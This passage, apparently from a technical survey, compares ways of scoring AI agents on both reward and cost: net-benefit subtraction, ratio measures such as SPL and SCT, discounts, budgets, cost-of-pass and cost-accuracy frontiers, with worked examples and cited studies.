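With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 calls and no tracker, and cost 31% less. But when the limit was 10 calls both with and without the tracker, the agent with the tracker used more of its allowance, which added 1.6 cents per question, and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher. At that limit, the tracker raises the net score if a correct answer is worth more than 1.6 / 0.025 = 64 cents.

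The tracker also starts by advising the agent how to use tools at different budget levels, so part of the gain may come from this advice rather than the running count. METR favours telling agents the budget and the scoring rule, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

### Where the order of the six runs changes

The six supplier runs had a cost scale of 1. At other values of λ they come out quite differently:

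| Run | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 | λ = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full success, cost 10 | 99 | 90 | 80 | 20 | −100 |
| B: full success, cost 25 | 97.5 | 75 | 50 | −100 | −400 |
| C: full success, cost 70 | 93 | 30 | −40 | −460 | −1,300 |
| D: partial answer, cost 4 | 59.6 | 56 | 52 | 28 | −20 |
| E: failure, cost 30 | −3 | −30 | −60 | −240 | −600 |
| F: no action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

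As λ grows, each run's net score falls in a straight line, and the expensive runs fall faster. Two runs tie at the point where the extra reward of one exactly pays for its extra cost:

λ* = (R₁ − R₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

A, B and C each earned 40 points more than D, but A cost 6 units more, B cost 21 more and C cost 66 more. As λ increases, D overtakes C at 40/66 ≈ 0.61, B at 40/21 ≈ 1.90 and A at 40/6 ≈ 6.67. D's score reaches zero at λ = 60/4 = 15, and above that doing nothing scores higher than all four.

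Some pairs never change places: A beats B and C at any positive λ, and F always beats E.

If λ is too small, costs have little effect on the score. C's cost is seven times A's, but at λ = 0.1 the difference is worth only 6 points. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone moves the success rate of an agent that passes 60% of them by about 5 points in either direction, so a 6-point gap could easily be noise.

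If λ is too large, the score rewards giving up. Above λ = 2.5, C, a complete and correct answer, scores lower than E, a failure that ended sooner. Above λ = 15, training an agent on this task with this score would teach it to do nothing.

The cost scale λ means little without its unit. Charging 1 point for each cent is the same as charging 100 points for each dollar, so a benchmark that reports only "λ = 1" leaves its cost scale unspecified.

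### Ways to choose the cost scale

Market prices are an obvious starting point because they convert tokens, searches and rented computers into dollars, and anyone can check them. They don't determine how many reward points a dollar is worth, which is the harder problem. Prices also change, so a benchmark should publish its token and call counts to let readers recalculate old results at new prices.

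Where no prices exist, designers often charge 1 for every action. This is easy to explain and works well enough when the actions are alike, but it makes the score depend on how the designer divides up the work. For example, opening a page and scrolling to the bottom lowers the score by 1 if the designer defines it as one action, and by 2 if it is split in two.

Another approach is to divide the cost by a cap and then choose a weight. Koenigstein (2026), in *AgensFlow*, does this in the reward for training a router, a program that decides which language model handles each part of a job and which steps to skip. The reward for a run is

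r = 1.0 · Q − 0.3 · C − 0.15 · ρ

where Q is the quality of the result on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by a language model, C is the token cost divided by a cap of 8,000 tokens, and ρ is a penalty for retries and failures. A run that uses 8,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, nearly a third of what a perfect result earns, and each 1,000 tokens cost 0.0375.

The charge per token depends on the cap as well as the weight, so raising the cap to 16,000 tokens would halve that charge even if the weight stayed at 0.3. If a designer counts everything above the cap as 1, tokens beyond it add nothing to the total charge. One advantage of a fixed cap over rescaling by the competitors' lowest and highest costs is that a new entrant can't change anyone else's score.

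Koenigstein presents 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 as default weights, without deriving them from what users would pay. This is reasonable for a training reward, because the weights only have to steer the router towards good behaviour, and one can check the results separately. In a benchmark, the same weights would help decide the ranking, so they would need a justification.

The remaining option is to base λ on what the result is worth to the person paying. If a company would pay $50 for the full list of price rises, and the full answer earns 100 points, then a dollar is worth 2 points. This gives λ a meaning outside the benchmark, but somebody has to put a price on success or failure.

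### The price of an error

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, by Michael Zellinger and Matt Thomson, is the most thorough attempt to do this for language models. In symbols, their dollar-priced reward for a query is

r = −(C + λ<sub>L</sub>·L + λ<sub>E</sub>·E + λ<sub>A</sub>·A)

C is the dollar cost of running the model and L is the delay. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system declines to answer. The three λs are what the user would pay to shorten the delay by one unit of time, to avoid one error, and to avoid one refusal.

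Here the price is set on errors and the cost of running the model is counted in dollars, so a higher price means a lower cost scale. If a success earns 100 points, and delay and refusals don't matter, a price of error of λ<sub>E</sub> dollars corresponds to a cost scale of 100/λ<sub>E</sub> points per dollar. Spending a dollar loses 1 point when an error costs $100, and 200 points when an error costs 50 cents.

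Zellinger and Thomson show how one might estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average payout in a malpractice case and multiply it by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one. To get that chance, they assume one case per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of the cases, and one error per 100 diagnoses:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

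They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000. Both figures are the price to a doctor who worries about lawsuits. Neither includes the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that cares about its patients should use a much higher price.

The price at which a better but more expensive model becomes worthwhile is

(extra cost + λ<sub>L</sub> × extra delay) / (reduction in error rate)

Suppose a model costs 5 cents more per question and cuts the error rate by 25 percentage points. It's the better choice if an error costs more than 0.05 / 0.25 = 20 cents. If it also takes two minutes longer per question and each minute of delay costs $10, that threshold rises to about $80, so even a modest charge for delay can affect the choice far more than the model's price does.

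Zellinger and Thomson tested models on questions with numeric answers from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They drew 500 questions from each of three difficulty levels and based the main comparisons on the hardest. They compared three models that reason at length before answering (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B-A22B) with three that don't (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question at June 2025 prices and took up to 10 times as long.

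Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and estimates how likely it is to be right. If the estimate is below a cut-off, the question goes to an expensive model, which was Qwen3 in every cascade. They tuned the cut-off on 250 questions and tested the cascade on another 250.

| Comparison | Price of delay | Price of error above which the first system wins |
|---|---|---|
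| Reasoning against non-reasoning models | None | $0.20 (results section) or $0.01 (abstract and conclusion) |
| Reasoning against non-reasoning models | Up to $5 a minute | About $10 |
| Reasoning against non-reasoning models | $10 a minute | $100 (results section) or $10 (introduction) |
| Qwen3 alone against a cascade | None | $0.10 |
| Qwen3 alone against a cascade | $0.50 a minute | $10 |
| Qwen3 alone against a cascade | $10 a minute | $1,000 |

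The paper's figures conflict in two places, and the larger ones are probably the ones to use because they accompany the detailed results. The 20-cent threshold comes from comparing the average of the three reasoning models with the average of the other three. A buyer would compare the best model from each group, which could give a different threshold.

The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an odd exception. It beat Qwen3 alone at almost every combination of prices, including those where an error cost $10,000. On its own, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Llama model, but it was much better at detecting its own wrong answers. It also graded all the answers in the study, which might have biased the results in its favor. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was small because the grader could see the correct answer.

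They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually take the most powerful model available, because errors cost much more than computing. A mistake that makes a person redo a five-minute task costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

This argument is convincing for single questions that cost a few cents, but it applies less well to agents. A Terminal-Bench run can cost a dollar or more, and the leading agents there had nearly the same success rate. If one agent costs $2 more per run and fails 5 percentage points less often, it is worth using only if a failure costs more than $40. That is true for many tasks, but not for many others. The models in the study are long out of date, so its dollar thresholds are mostly of historical interest, but the method still works with new models and prices.

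### Setting a budget instead of a price

Some planning researchers limit cost instead of converting it into reward. In oversubscription planning, the available resources can't cover every goal, so the planner looks for the most valuable set of goals it can achieve within a fixed budget. The term comes from Smith, who worked at NASA. Telescopes such as Hubble get far more requests than they can fulfil, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that interest geologists before it runs short of time or energy.

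Katz and Mirkis (2016) explain in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* that net-benefit planning subtracts cost from value, which assumes that the two are comparable. Oversubscription planning doesn't assume this, so it limits cost instead.

Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, write the two measures of a plan π side by side. With u for the value of the final state, c for the total cost and b for the budget, they are

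net benefit: Q(π) = u(π) − c(π)

oversubscription: Q(π) = u(π) if c(π) ≤ b, and −∞ otherwise

They then sort four kinds of planning by whether value and cost are strict requirements or matters of degree:

| | Lower cost is better | Cost must stay within a budget |
|---|---|---|
| **More value is better** | Net-benefit planning | Oversubscription planning |
| **The plan must reach the goal** | Classical planning | Cost-bounded planning |

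A budget makes most sense when the agent can't get more of the resource. In Speck's example, a drone's battery holds 20 units. A picture of one site is worth 10 and a picture of another is worth 15. Taking both would use 24 units, and taking only the more valuable one would use 18. Subtraction at λ = 1 gives the first plan 25 − 24 = 1 and the second 15 − 18 = −3, so the plan in which the drone runs out of power scores higher. With the budget, the drone takes only the more valuable picture and returns.

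Smith's rover example shows why one can't simply assign a separate cost to each goal. The rover has 8 units of energy. Driving to the first rock uses 4, taking a soil sample there uses 3 and taking a picture uses 1. The rover can do both tasks with 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 units because it makes the drive only once. Counting the drive separately for each goal would give 7 for the sample and 5 for the picture, a total of 12, and wrongly suggest that the rover can do only one of them. Smith's method treats the choice of goals as a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the salesman has a fixed amount of petrol and there is a prize in each city.

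Budgets also make the calculation harder. If the goals are independent, the net-benefit problem is easy because a planner can consider them one at a time and take every goal worth more than it costs. With a budget, choosing one goal can rule out others. If the budget is 10, and the goals are worth 60, 50 and 50 at costs of 6, 5 and 5, taking the most valuable one leaves no room for another, while the other two together are worth 100. Katz and Mirkis proved that the budgeted problem is NP-complete even when the goals are independent, although it is manageable when the budget is a small whole number.

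*PDDL benchmarks for oversubscription planning* (2019) takes standard planning problems, gives each original goal a value of 10, and sets the budget at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the cost of the best known plan for achieving all the goals. Speck's planner found a provably best plan for 1,271 of 1,667 problems at the 25% budget and for 802 at the 100% budget, since a larger budget leaves more plans to search through.

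Budgets can also shrink after planning is over. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) starts from a finished plan whose total action cost exceeds the new budget. Its methods remove actions that serve the less valuable goals and keep the rest in their original order, leaving the most valuable reduced plan that fits the budget.

Among the six supplier runs, D is best with a budget of 4 to 9 units, and A is best with a budget of 10 or more. From 25 units up, B ties with A, because unspent money earns no credit under a budget. Speck breaks such ties in favour of the cheaper plan.

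Setting a budget doesn't entirely avoid the question of price. Suppose the company has allowed 9 units and somebody asks for one more. The extra unit would allow A instead of D, which costs 6 more units and earns 40 more points. A company that refuses is acting as if it had better uses for the money, so it has had to think about what the answer is worth. The planner also still needs to know how much each goal is worth relative to the others.

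Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, drop that requirement too. They argue that users often can't express their preferences as numbers. Their tool keeps the cost limit but assigns no values to the optional goals. It shows the user which goals can't be achieved together, and the user decides what to give up. Similarly, Smith argued in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning for Mars missions has to start before the goals and objectives are settled. But when Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool on six colleagues, they still gave each goal a numerical value so that the participants had something to aim for, and they admit that this contradicts their assumption.

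### Reporting rankings over a range of prices

Since users weigh costs differently, benchmark designers can report the values of λ at which the ranking changes instead of defending a single value. For the six supplier runs, the order changes eight times, at λ = 0.61, 1.43, 1.90, 2.5, 4, 6.67, 10 and 15, but the winner changes only twice. A is best up to 6.67, D is best from there to 15, and doing nothing is best after that. A reader who knows only that a unit of cost is worth between 1 and 5 points doesn't need a more precise value, because A wins throughout that range.

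When there is more than one price, a grid can show which model is best at each combination of prices. Zellinger and Thomson made such a grid, varying the price of an error from $0.0001 to $10,000 and the price of delay from $0 to $10 a minute. Three of the six models were best in nearly all the cells. A buyer could misjudge the price of an error by a factor of ten and often still pick the right model.

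For a fixed set of runs, the net score is linear in λ, so averaging it over all plausible values of λ gives the same result as scoring at the average λ. A ranking based on that average would still depend on the choice of λ values, and publishing only the average would hide the values at which agents' scores cross.

The crossings can also have wide margins of error, because each one divides one uncertain difference by another. The 64-cent threshold for the Budget Tracker comes from a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the true gain is 1 point, the threshold is $1.60, and if it is 4 points, the threshold is 40 cents. A benchmark should give a range for each crossing.

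Scoring the same runs at several values of λ assumes that the agent would have acted the same way at each value, which is true if it wasn't told λ. An agent that knows λ is 1 is right to continue past the suppliers' names to the full answer, but if it knows λ is 8, it should stop at the names. Rescoring its λ = 1 runs at 8 therefore makes it look more wasteful than it would have been. If the agent knows λ, the tester has to rerun the tasks at each value, and most budgets will probably allow only four or five values spread across the plausible range.

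## Ratios, discounts, budgets and frontiers as alternatives to subtraction

Benchmarks that account for cost often divide by it, limit it, or plot it on a second axis instead of subtracting it. These methods can rank the same runs differently because each is suited to a different question about cost.

### Dividing by the cost

A ratio score divides the cost of a reference solution by the agent's cost. The version below allows partial credit and has a cap, so a run gains nothing by costing less than the reference:

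S = (R / 100) × c<sub>ref</sub> / max(c, c<sub>ref</sub>)

R is the task reward, c is the run's total action cost and c<sub>ref</sub> is the cost of the reference solution. With run A as the reference, the supplier runs score as follows:

| Run | Task reward | Total action cost | Net score at λ = 1 | Ratio score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full success | 100 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 |
| B: full success | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.40 |
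| C: full success | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.14 |
| D: partial answer | 60 | 4 | 56 | 0.60 |
| E: failure | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| F: no action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D now beats B because a ratio measures relative rather than absolute excess. B cost 15 units more than the reference, so subtraction takes away 15 points. But B cost 2.5 times as much as the reference, so division takes away 60% of its reward. D cost less than the reference, so it loses nothing.

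Under a ratio, the penalty for each extra unit also shrinks as the run goes on. For a full success, going from 10 units to 11 lowers the score by 9 points out of 100, while going from 70 to 71 lowers it by 0.2. This shrinking penalty, which no single λ can reproduce, gives an agent that has already used too many units little reason to start limiting its use.

If several runs fully complete the same task and none costs less than the reference, both methods rank them by cost. Averages over several tasks can still disagree. Suppose agents J and K each complete two tasks, whose reference costs are 2 and 50. J's costs are 4 and 50, and K's are 2 and 60. J's average ratio score is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and K's is (1 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.92, but subtraction favors J because its total cost is 54 units and K's is 62. Subtraction is more useful for finding the agent with the lowest total cost, while the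 ratio better shows how closely an agent approaches the reference on tasks of very different sizes.

A ratio has no units, so the designer doesn't have to choose λ, but the formula still fixes a trade-off between reward and cost. Above the reference cost, doubling the cost cancels out doubling the reward. The order of the runs can also depend on the reference. If the reference cost were 5, A would score 0.5 and D would still score 0.6, so D would win. With subtraction, the choice of reference changes each run's regret but never the order.

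The ratio also gives E and F the same score, since zero reward stays zero regardless of action costs. In the earlier quitting example, the agent has a one-in-four chance of success for another 30 units. It should stop under subtraction but continue under a ratio score, because failing after more actions would still score zero.

*ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator, combines partial credit with a capped ratio in just this way. Its reference is the number of actions in an expert demonstration. The task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions, and an agent that slices the potato but forgets to heat it meets two of them, which earns 0.5. If it took twice as many actions as the expert, it earns 0.25. The expert's count covers the whole task, so an agent that does half the job and stops will often lose nothing for inefficiency, like run D. (Planning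 competitions score plans with a cost ratio too, and ARC-AGI-3 squares one.)

### Success weighted by Path Length

The best-known ratio score comes from robot navigation, where researchers had been using many incompatible tests. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a single main measure, Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ S<sub>i</sub> · ℓ<sub>i</sub> / max(p<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>)

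N is the number of test runs. In run i, S<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p<sub>i</sub> is the length of the path the robot took. The robot succeeds only if it stops near the goal and signals that it is done.

A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest path has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary. *EffiNav* (2026) separates the two by dividing SPL by the success rate, which gives 1 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. But a robot that succeeds only on the easy routes may look very efficient by this measure.

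*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) adopted SPL for robots that search for objects, but listed its known faults. One is that every failure scores zero, so a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the target radius scores the same as one that never moved.

This also makes SPL noisy. Suppose a robot's paths are always 90% efficient, but small movement errors make it stop just inside the radius half the time and just outside it otherwise. Its runs are almost identical, yet they score either 0.9 or 0. The average of 100 such runs has a standard error of 0.045, so two equally good robots could easily score 0.06 apart. Subtraction has the same problem, because the noise comes from all-or-nothing success, not from how cost is treated.

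Partial credit reduces the noise. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports a variant, Soft-SPL, which replaces success with the share of the original distance that the robot has closed. This is useful for diagnosing a robot's navigation, but a user who wants something from the kitchen gets little from a robot that stops halfway.

Another fault of SPL is that it counts distance but not turns on the spot. A robot could turn full circle before every move to get a panoramic view without lowering its SPL. But Batra and colleagues point out that distance doesn't depend on how a robot's designer divides movement into actions, so using it allows comparisons between different robots. *ADAPT* (2026), which covers robots in unlit factories, reports both SPL and a version that counts actions, which reflects wasted turns.

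SPL scores on short and long routes aren't comparable either. A one-metre detour gives a score of 2/3 = 0.67 on a two-metre route and 30/31 = 0.97 on a 30-metre route, so small detours have little effect on scores in a data set with mostly long routes. Subtraction would penalise both detours equally, but it would penalise a robot whose path is 10% longer than necessary far more on a long route than on a short one.

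On long, difficult tasks, robots seldom succeed and their paths are much longer than the shortest one, so SPL can be too close to zero to distinguish one robot from another. *Collaborative Visual Navigation* (2021) therefore divides the maximum number of steps allowed by the number the robot used. With a limit of 500, a success in 250 steps scores 2 and a success in 50 scores 10. This score doesn't require knowing the shortest path, but a few quick runs can dominate the average, and raising the limit can raise the scores without a change in behaviour.

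The shortest path may also be the wrong standard for a robot that has to explore. *VLN-NF* (2026) includes instructions to find objects that aren't there. A robot that glances into the room and reports the object missing might be right by luck, and SPL would reward it for the short path. The benchmark's main score therefore penalizes exploring too little as well as too much. A robot that explores half or twice the reference length gets half the credit.

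### The shortest path and the fastest

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, changed the resource and kept the ratio. In place of path lengths, their measure, SCT, uses the fastest possible time T and the robot's actual time C:

SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

They compared a robot that has to stop before it turns with one that can turn while moving. Both had the same maximum speeds. The robot that stops can follow the shortest path closely, while the other takes wider curves but arrives sooner. On two routes through a real apartment, with three runs per robot on each, the averages were:

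| Robot | Time | Distance | SPL | SCT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops to turn | 73.5 s | 6.81 m | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Turns while moving | 47.8 s | 6.95 m | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The SPL gap is within the margin of error in such a small test, but the same reversal appeared in simulation. On the routes that every robot completed, the robot that stops had a higher SPL than the other (about 0.95 versus 0.92) but a lower SCT (0.72 versus 0.94).

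SCT also penalizes pausing and turning on the spot, which fixes one of SPL's faults, but it still gives all failures the same score. It is also harder to compute, because the fastest path depends on how the robot moves. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a search algorithm to estimate that path. They measured both robots against the fastest time for the more agile one. If they had measured each robot against its own fastest time, the less agile robot could have earned a perfect score despite taking longer.

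Their training reward, unlike their score, used subtraction. In the later stages of training, a robot received 2.5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for every step, so its total reward was negative if it took more than 250 steps to succeed. Early in training, they also gave points for getting closer to the goal. Without those points, a robot that rarely reached the goal might have learned to stop immediately to avoid the step penalty.

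### Discounts and budgets that shrink the reward

A multiplicative discount removes a fixed percentage of the remaining reward for each unit of cost:

S = R · γ<sup>c</sup>

A discount multiplies the reward R by γ for each unit of cost c, so if γ is 0.99, each unit removes 1% of the remaining reward. The logarithm of the score S is then log S = log R − c · log(1/γ), which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the logarithm of the reward. When the cost exceeds the reference cost, a ratio score uses the logarithm of the cost as well. Under both methods, a cost increase that outweighs a 10% gain in a small reward also outweighs a 10% gain in a large one.

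The discount can represent the risk that the reward disappears. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance that a competitor publishes the list of price rises first, making the agent's answer worthless. The expected value of an answer after c minutes is then R × 0.99<sup>c</sup>. Subtraction better describes money spent on tokens, because a search costs the same whether the answer is worth $10 or $1,000.

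*AgentSLABench* combines success with budgets for time, money and memory. Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *AgentSLABench*, define its Efficiency-Adjusted Success Rate for a run as

success × min(1, time budget / time) × min(1, cost budget / cost) × min(1, memory budget / memory)

Each factor is a capped ratio with a budget in place of the reference cost. The score shows whether the agent succeeded within the user's limits and, if not, how far it exceeded them. It gives no credit for saving money below the budget. However, Madiraju and Madiraju also write that the score is 0 for any run over budget, which contradicts the formula. The two readings give very different results for the supplier runs, shown here with a cost budget of 20 and next to the discount:

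| Run | Discount, γ = 0.99 | Budget of 20, by the formula | Budget of 20, zero if exceeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full success, cost 10 | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |
| B: full success, cost 25 | 77.8 | 80 | 0 |
| C: full success, cost 70 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| D: partial answer, cost 4 | 57.6 | 60 | 60 |
| E: failure, cost 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F: no action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discount and the formula both rank the first four runs in the same order as the net score does at λ = 1. The agreement is partly luck, because D would overtake B under the discount if γ were 0.97.

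Multiplying several factors can penalize one excess more than once. Long runs usually use more tokens, so the time and cost factors often fall together. An agent that uses twice the allowed time, money and memory scores 1/8.

The published results don't show whether the adjustment is useful, because the adjusted success rate equals the plain one in every reported case. The budgets appear to have been very loose. Madiraju and Madiraju report that their code-writing agent used 95% of its time budget, but its median run took 2.84 seconds of the 300 allowed, or just under 1%. The benchmark also stops runs that exceed the time or memory limit and records them as failures, so the gradual penalty for those two resources can never apply.

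### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Testers can also fix a budget and compare the rewards agents earn within it, or fix a target reward and compare the costs of reaching it. The fixed target resembles Simon's aspiration level, except that the tester chooses it.

If two runs cost the same, the one with the higher reward also has the higher net score, whatever the value of λ. If they have the same reward, the cheaper one wins at any positive λ. Fixed budgets and targets therefore agree with subtraction as long as the tester really has held the other quantity constant. Different budgets can still give different winners:

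| Spending | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of agent G | 40 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Score of agent H | 55 | 65 | 70 | 72 |

H is ahead by 15 points at a budget of 5, and G is ahead by 15 at a budget of 35. G needs a budget of 15 to reach a target of 70, and H needs 35. H never reaches a target of 85, so there is no budget to report for it. If each agent uses the budget that maximizes its net score, G's net score is higher when λ is below 1.5 and H's is higher when λ is above 1.5.

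A fixed budget works well when a larger one would hardly raise the score. METR describes the common practice of giving agents enough tokens for their scores to level off. If the scores never level off, the result depends on the budget the tester chose. Some testers choose a low budget because with a larger one the agents would solve nearly everything and their scores would be too similar to compare.

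Fixed targets are popular for tracking how fast a given ability gets cheaper, but they can miss progress. METR notes that new models often reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. This progress doesn't show up if the target is low, and if it is high, the older models have no finite cost to compare.

When comparing an agent with a person, a tester can divide the human cost by the agent's cost or subtract the agent's cost from the human cost. If a person would charge $1,000 for a job that an agent does for $100, the agent is 10 times cheaper and saves $900. If the agent does a $10 job for 10 cents, it is 100 times cheaper but saves only $9.90. A company deciding which job to automate first should look at the savings and at how often each job comes up.

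### The cost of one success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, ask how much a user should expect to pay for one correct answer. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. The cost-of-pass is therefore

v = C / p

If one agent had made all six supplier runs, it would have spent 139 units on three full successes, or about 46 per success. This figure, the cost-of-pass, includes the cost of failures, unlike a ratio score. It is infinite for an agent that never succeeds.

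If a success is worth V points, the average net score of one attempt is

pV − λC = p(V − λv)

This is positive exactly when λv is less than V. So once someone has put a value on success, cost-of-pass and subtraction give the same answer about whether an agent is worth running. But they can rank agents differently. Agents X and Y from earlier tied on average net score, but X's cost-of-pass is 5 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3 and Y's is 35 / 0.9 ≈ 38.9.

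The two measures disagree because cost-of-pass assumes that the agent can retry. If the user can recognise a failure and run the agent again, cost-of-pass is the better guide, because X eventually delivers the 100-point answer for 8.3 units on average, a net score of 91.7, compared with 61.1 for Y. If the agent has only one attempt, as when it sends an email to a customer, the net score of a single attempt is the better guide. Cost-of-pass also leaves out the time or money needed to check each answer and any harm that a wrong answer does.

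Independence is a strong assumption. An agent with a 60% success rate may always solve the same 60% of tasks and never the rest, in which case retries achieve nothing. Erol and colleagues therefore estimate the success probability for each problem separately. They add a human expert as a fallback, because some problems would otherwise have an infinite cost-of-pass and make the average infinite. The "frontier cost-of-pass" of a problem is the price of the cheapest option, whether a model or the expert. This is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the user knows in advance which problems to send to the expert.

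They used the measure to test whether common ways of improving accuracy are worth their cost. Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, did not improve the measure on any of six data sets. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, at least two of three independent answers will be right 64.8% of the time, but the cost triples. If one answer costs C, the cost-of-pass rises from C / 0.6 = 1.67C to 3C / 0.648 = 4.63C. Voting is a poor choice for someone who can check answers and retry, but a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may be glad to pay for the extra accuracy.

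### Cost–accuracy frontiers

A frontier keeps cost and reward separate instead of combining them into one number. The tester plots every agent by cost and accuracy and marks an agent unless another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among the supplier runs, A, D and F are on the frontier. B and C are not, because A achieves the same result at lower cost, and E is not, because F achieves E's result at lower cost.

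Princeton University's *AI Agents That Matter* made an influential case for plotting agents' accuracy against their cost. It found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, simple strategies such as calling a language model several times were more accurate than complex agents and cost much less.

A, D and F are also the three runs with the highest net score at some value of λ. Not every run on a frontier has this property. Suppose a seventh run earns 75 points at a cost of 7. No run beats it on both measures, so it belongs on the frontier. But using A for half the jobs and D for the other half also costs 7 on average and earns 80. The seventh run therefore doesn't have the highest net score at any λ, because it beats D only if λ is below 5 and beats A only if λ is above 8.33.

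Some testers remove such points by drawing the frontier as straight lines between the best agents, a shape called the convex hull. Every agent at a corner of the hull is the best choice for some λ, which is the slope of a line that touches the hull at that corner. But the seventh run could still be the right one for a buyer who needs at least 70 points on every job. It is the cheapest run that qualifies, and a mixture that averages 80 by alternating between 60 and 100 falls short on half the jobs.

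Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, drew convex hulls for nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. They made 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total, and recorded every call to a model. They included a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to run an agent.

Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on seven of the nine frontiers, and DeepSeek R1 was on none. The program around the model also mattered. On a web-navigation benchmark, two combinations of model and program differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, though one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

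Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that it reduced accuracy in most cases. Accuracy still tended to rise with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. For the Anthropic models, "high" effort meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is not much for a long task. These results come from 2025 models and may not hold for current ones, but they show that testers should measure the benefit of extra reasoning instead of assuming it.

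The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on three of eight frontiers when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens, but only one when they used dollars, because its tokens were expensive. Dollar frontiers can go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, and a cut that large can move a model onto the frontier.

A plot of accuracy against dollars also leaves out the harm done by failures. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card number both get zero accuracy on the task. A net score can subtract a penalty for the leak if the benchmark detects it and the designer decides how large the penalty is. A frontier would need a separate axis for harm. Adding axes for harm, delay or energy tends to leave more agents on the frontier, until it rules out hardly any.

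Luck can also distort frontiers. If several agents have similar costs and equal ability, the one with the luckiest runs will appear on the frontier and the others will seem inferior. Error bars help, as does repeating the runs near the frontier before relying on the results.

A frontier rules out B, C and E without anyone having to choose λ, but somebody still has to decide what the missing price rises are worth before the company can choose between using A, using D and leaving the job undone. On a public leaderboard, it makes sense to leave that decision to readers, but a program that automatically picks an agent for each job needs a λ, a budget or a minimum standard.

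## Comparing agents with an optimum that nobody can compute

Regret and ratio scores both need a reference solution, ideally the optimal one. Nobody knows the optimal solution to most agent tasks, so benchmark designers use a substitute, such as the best solution anyone has found, a route computed in advance, a model answer, or human performance. The choice of substitute can change which agent ranks first.

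### Why the optimum is usually unknown

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In ARC-AGI-3 games, a player has up to six keys, including one for undo, and in some games can also click on any cell of a 64 × 64 grid. Six keys alone allow 36 sequences of two moves, about 60 million of ten and about 8 × 10<sup>38</sup> of fifty. With clicks, each move has up to 4,102 options.

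Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, which makes the problem smaller. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how it maps a level as a graph, with one node for each position and one link for each move. If the graph is complete, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the fewest moves needed to win. The first level of one game was small enough for the foundation to calculate that random play wins exactly one time in 355. On larger levels, the mapping program stops when it reaches a limit on time or size, so the optimum may lie in the unmapped part.

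An agent that types commands or browses the web can write any text as its next action, and nobody can rewind a live website to try the alternatives. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping their environments small, as DetourBench does, or by making the optimum computable by design, as CostBench does.

### Finding a solution and proving it cheapest

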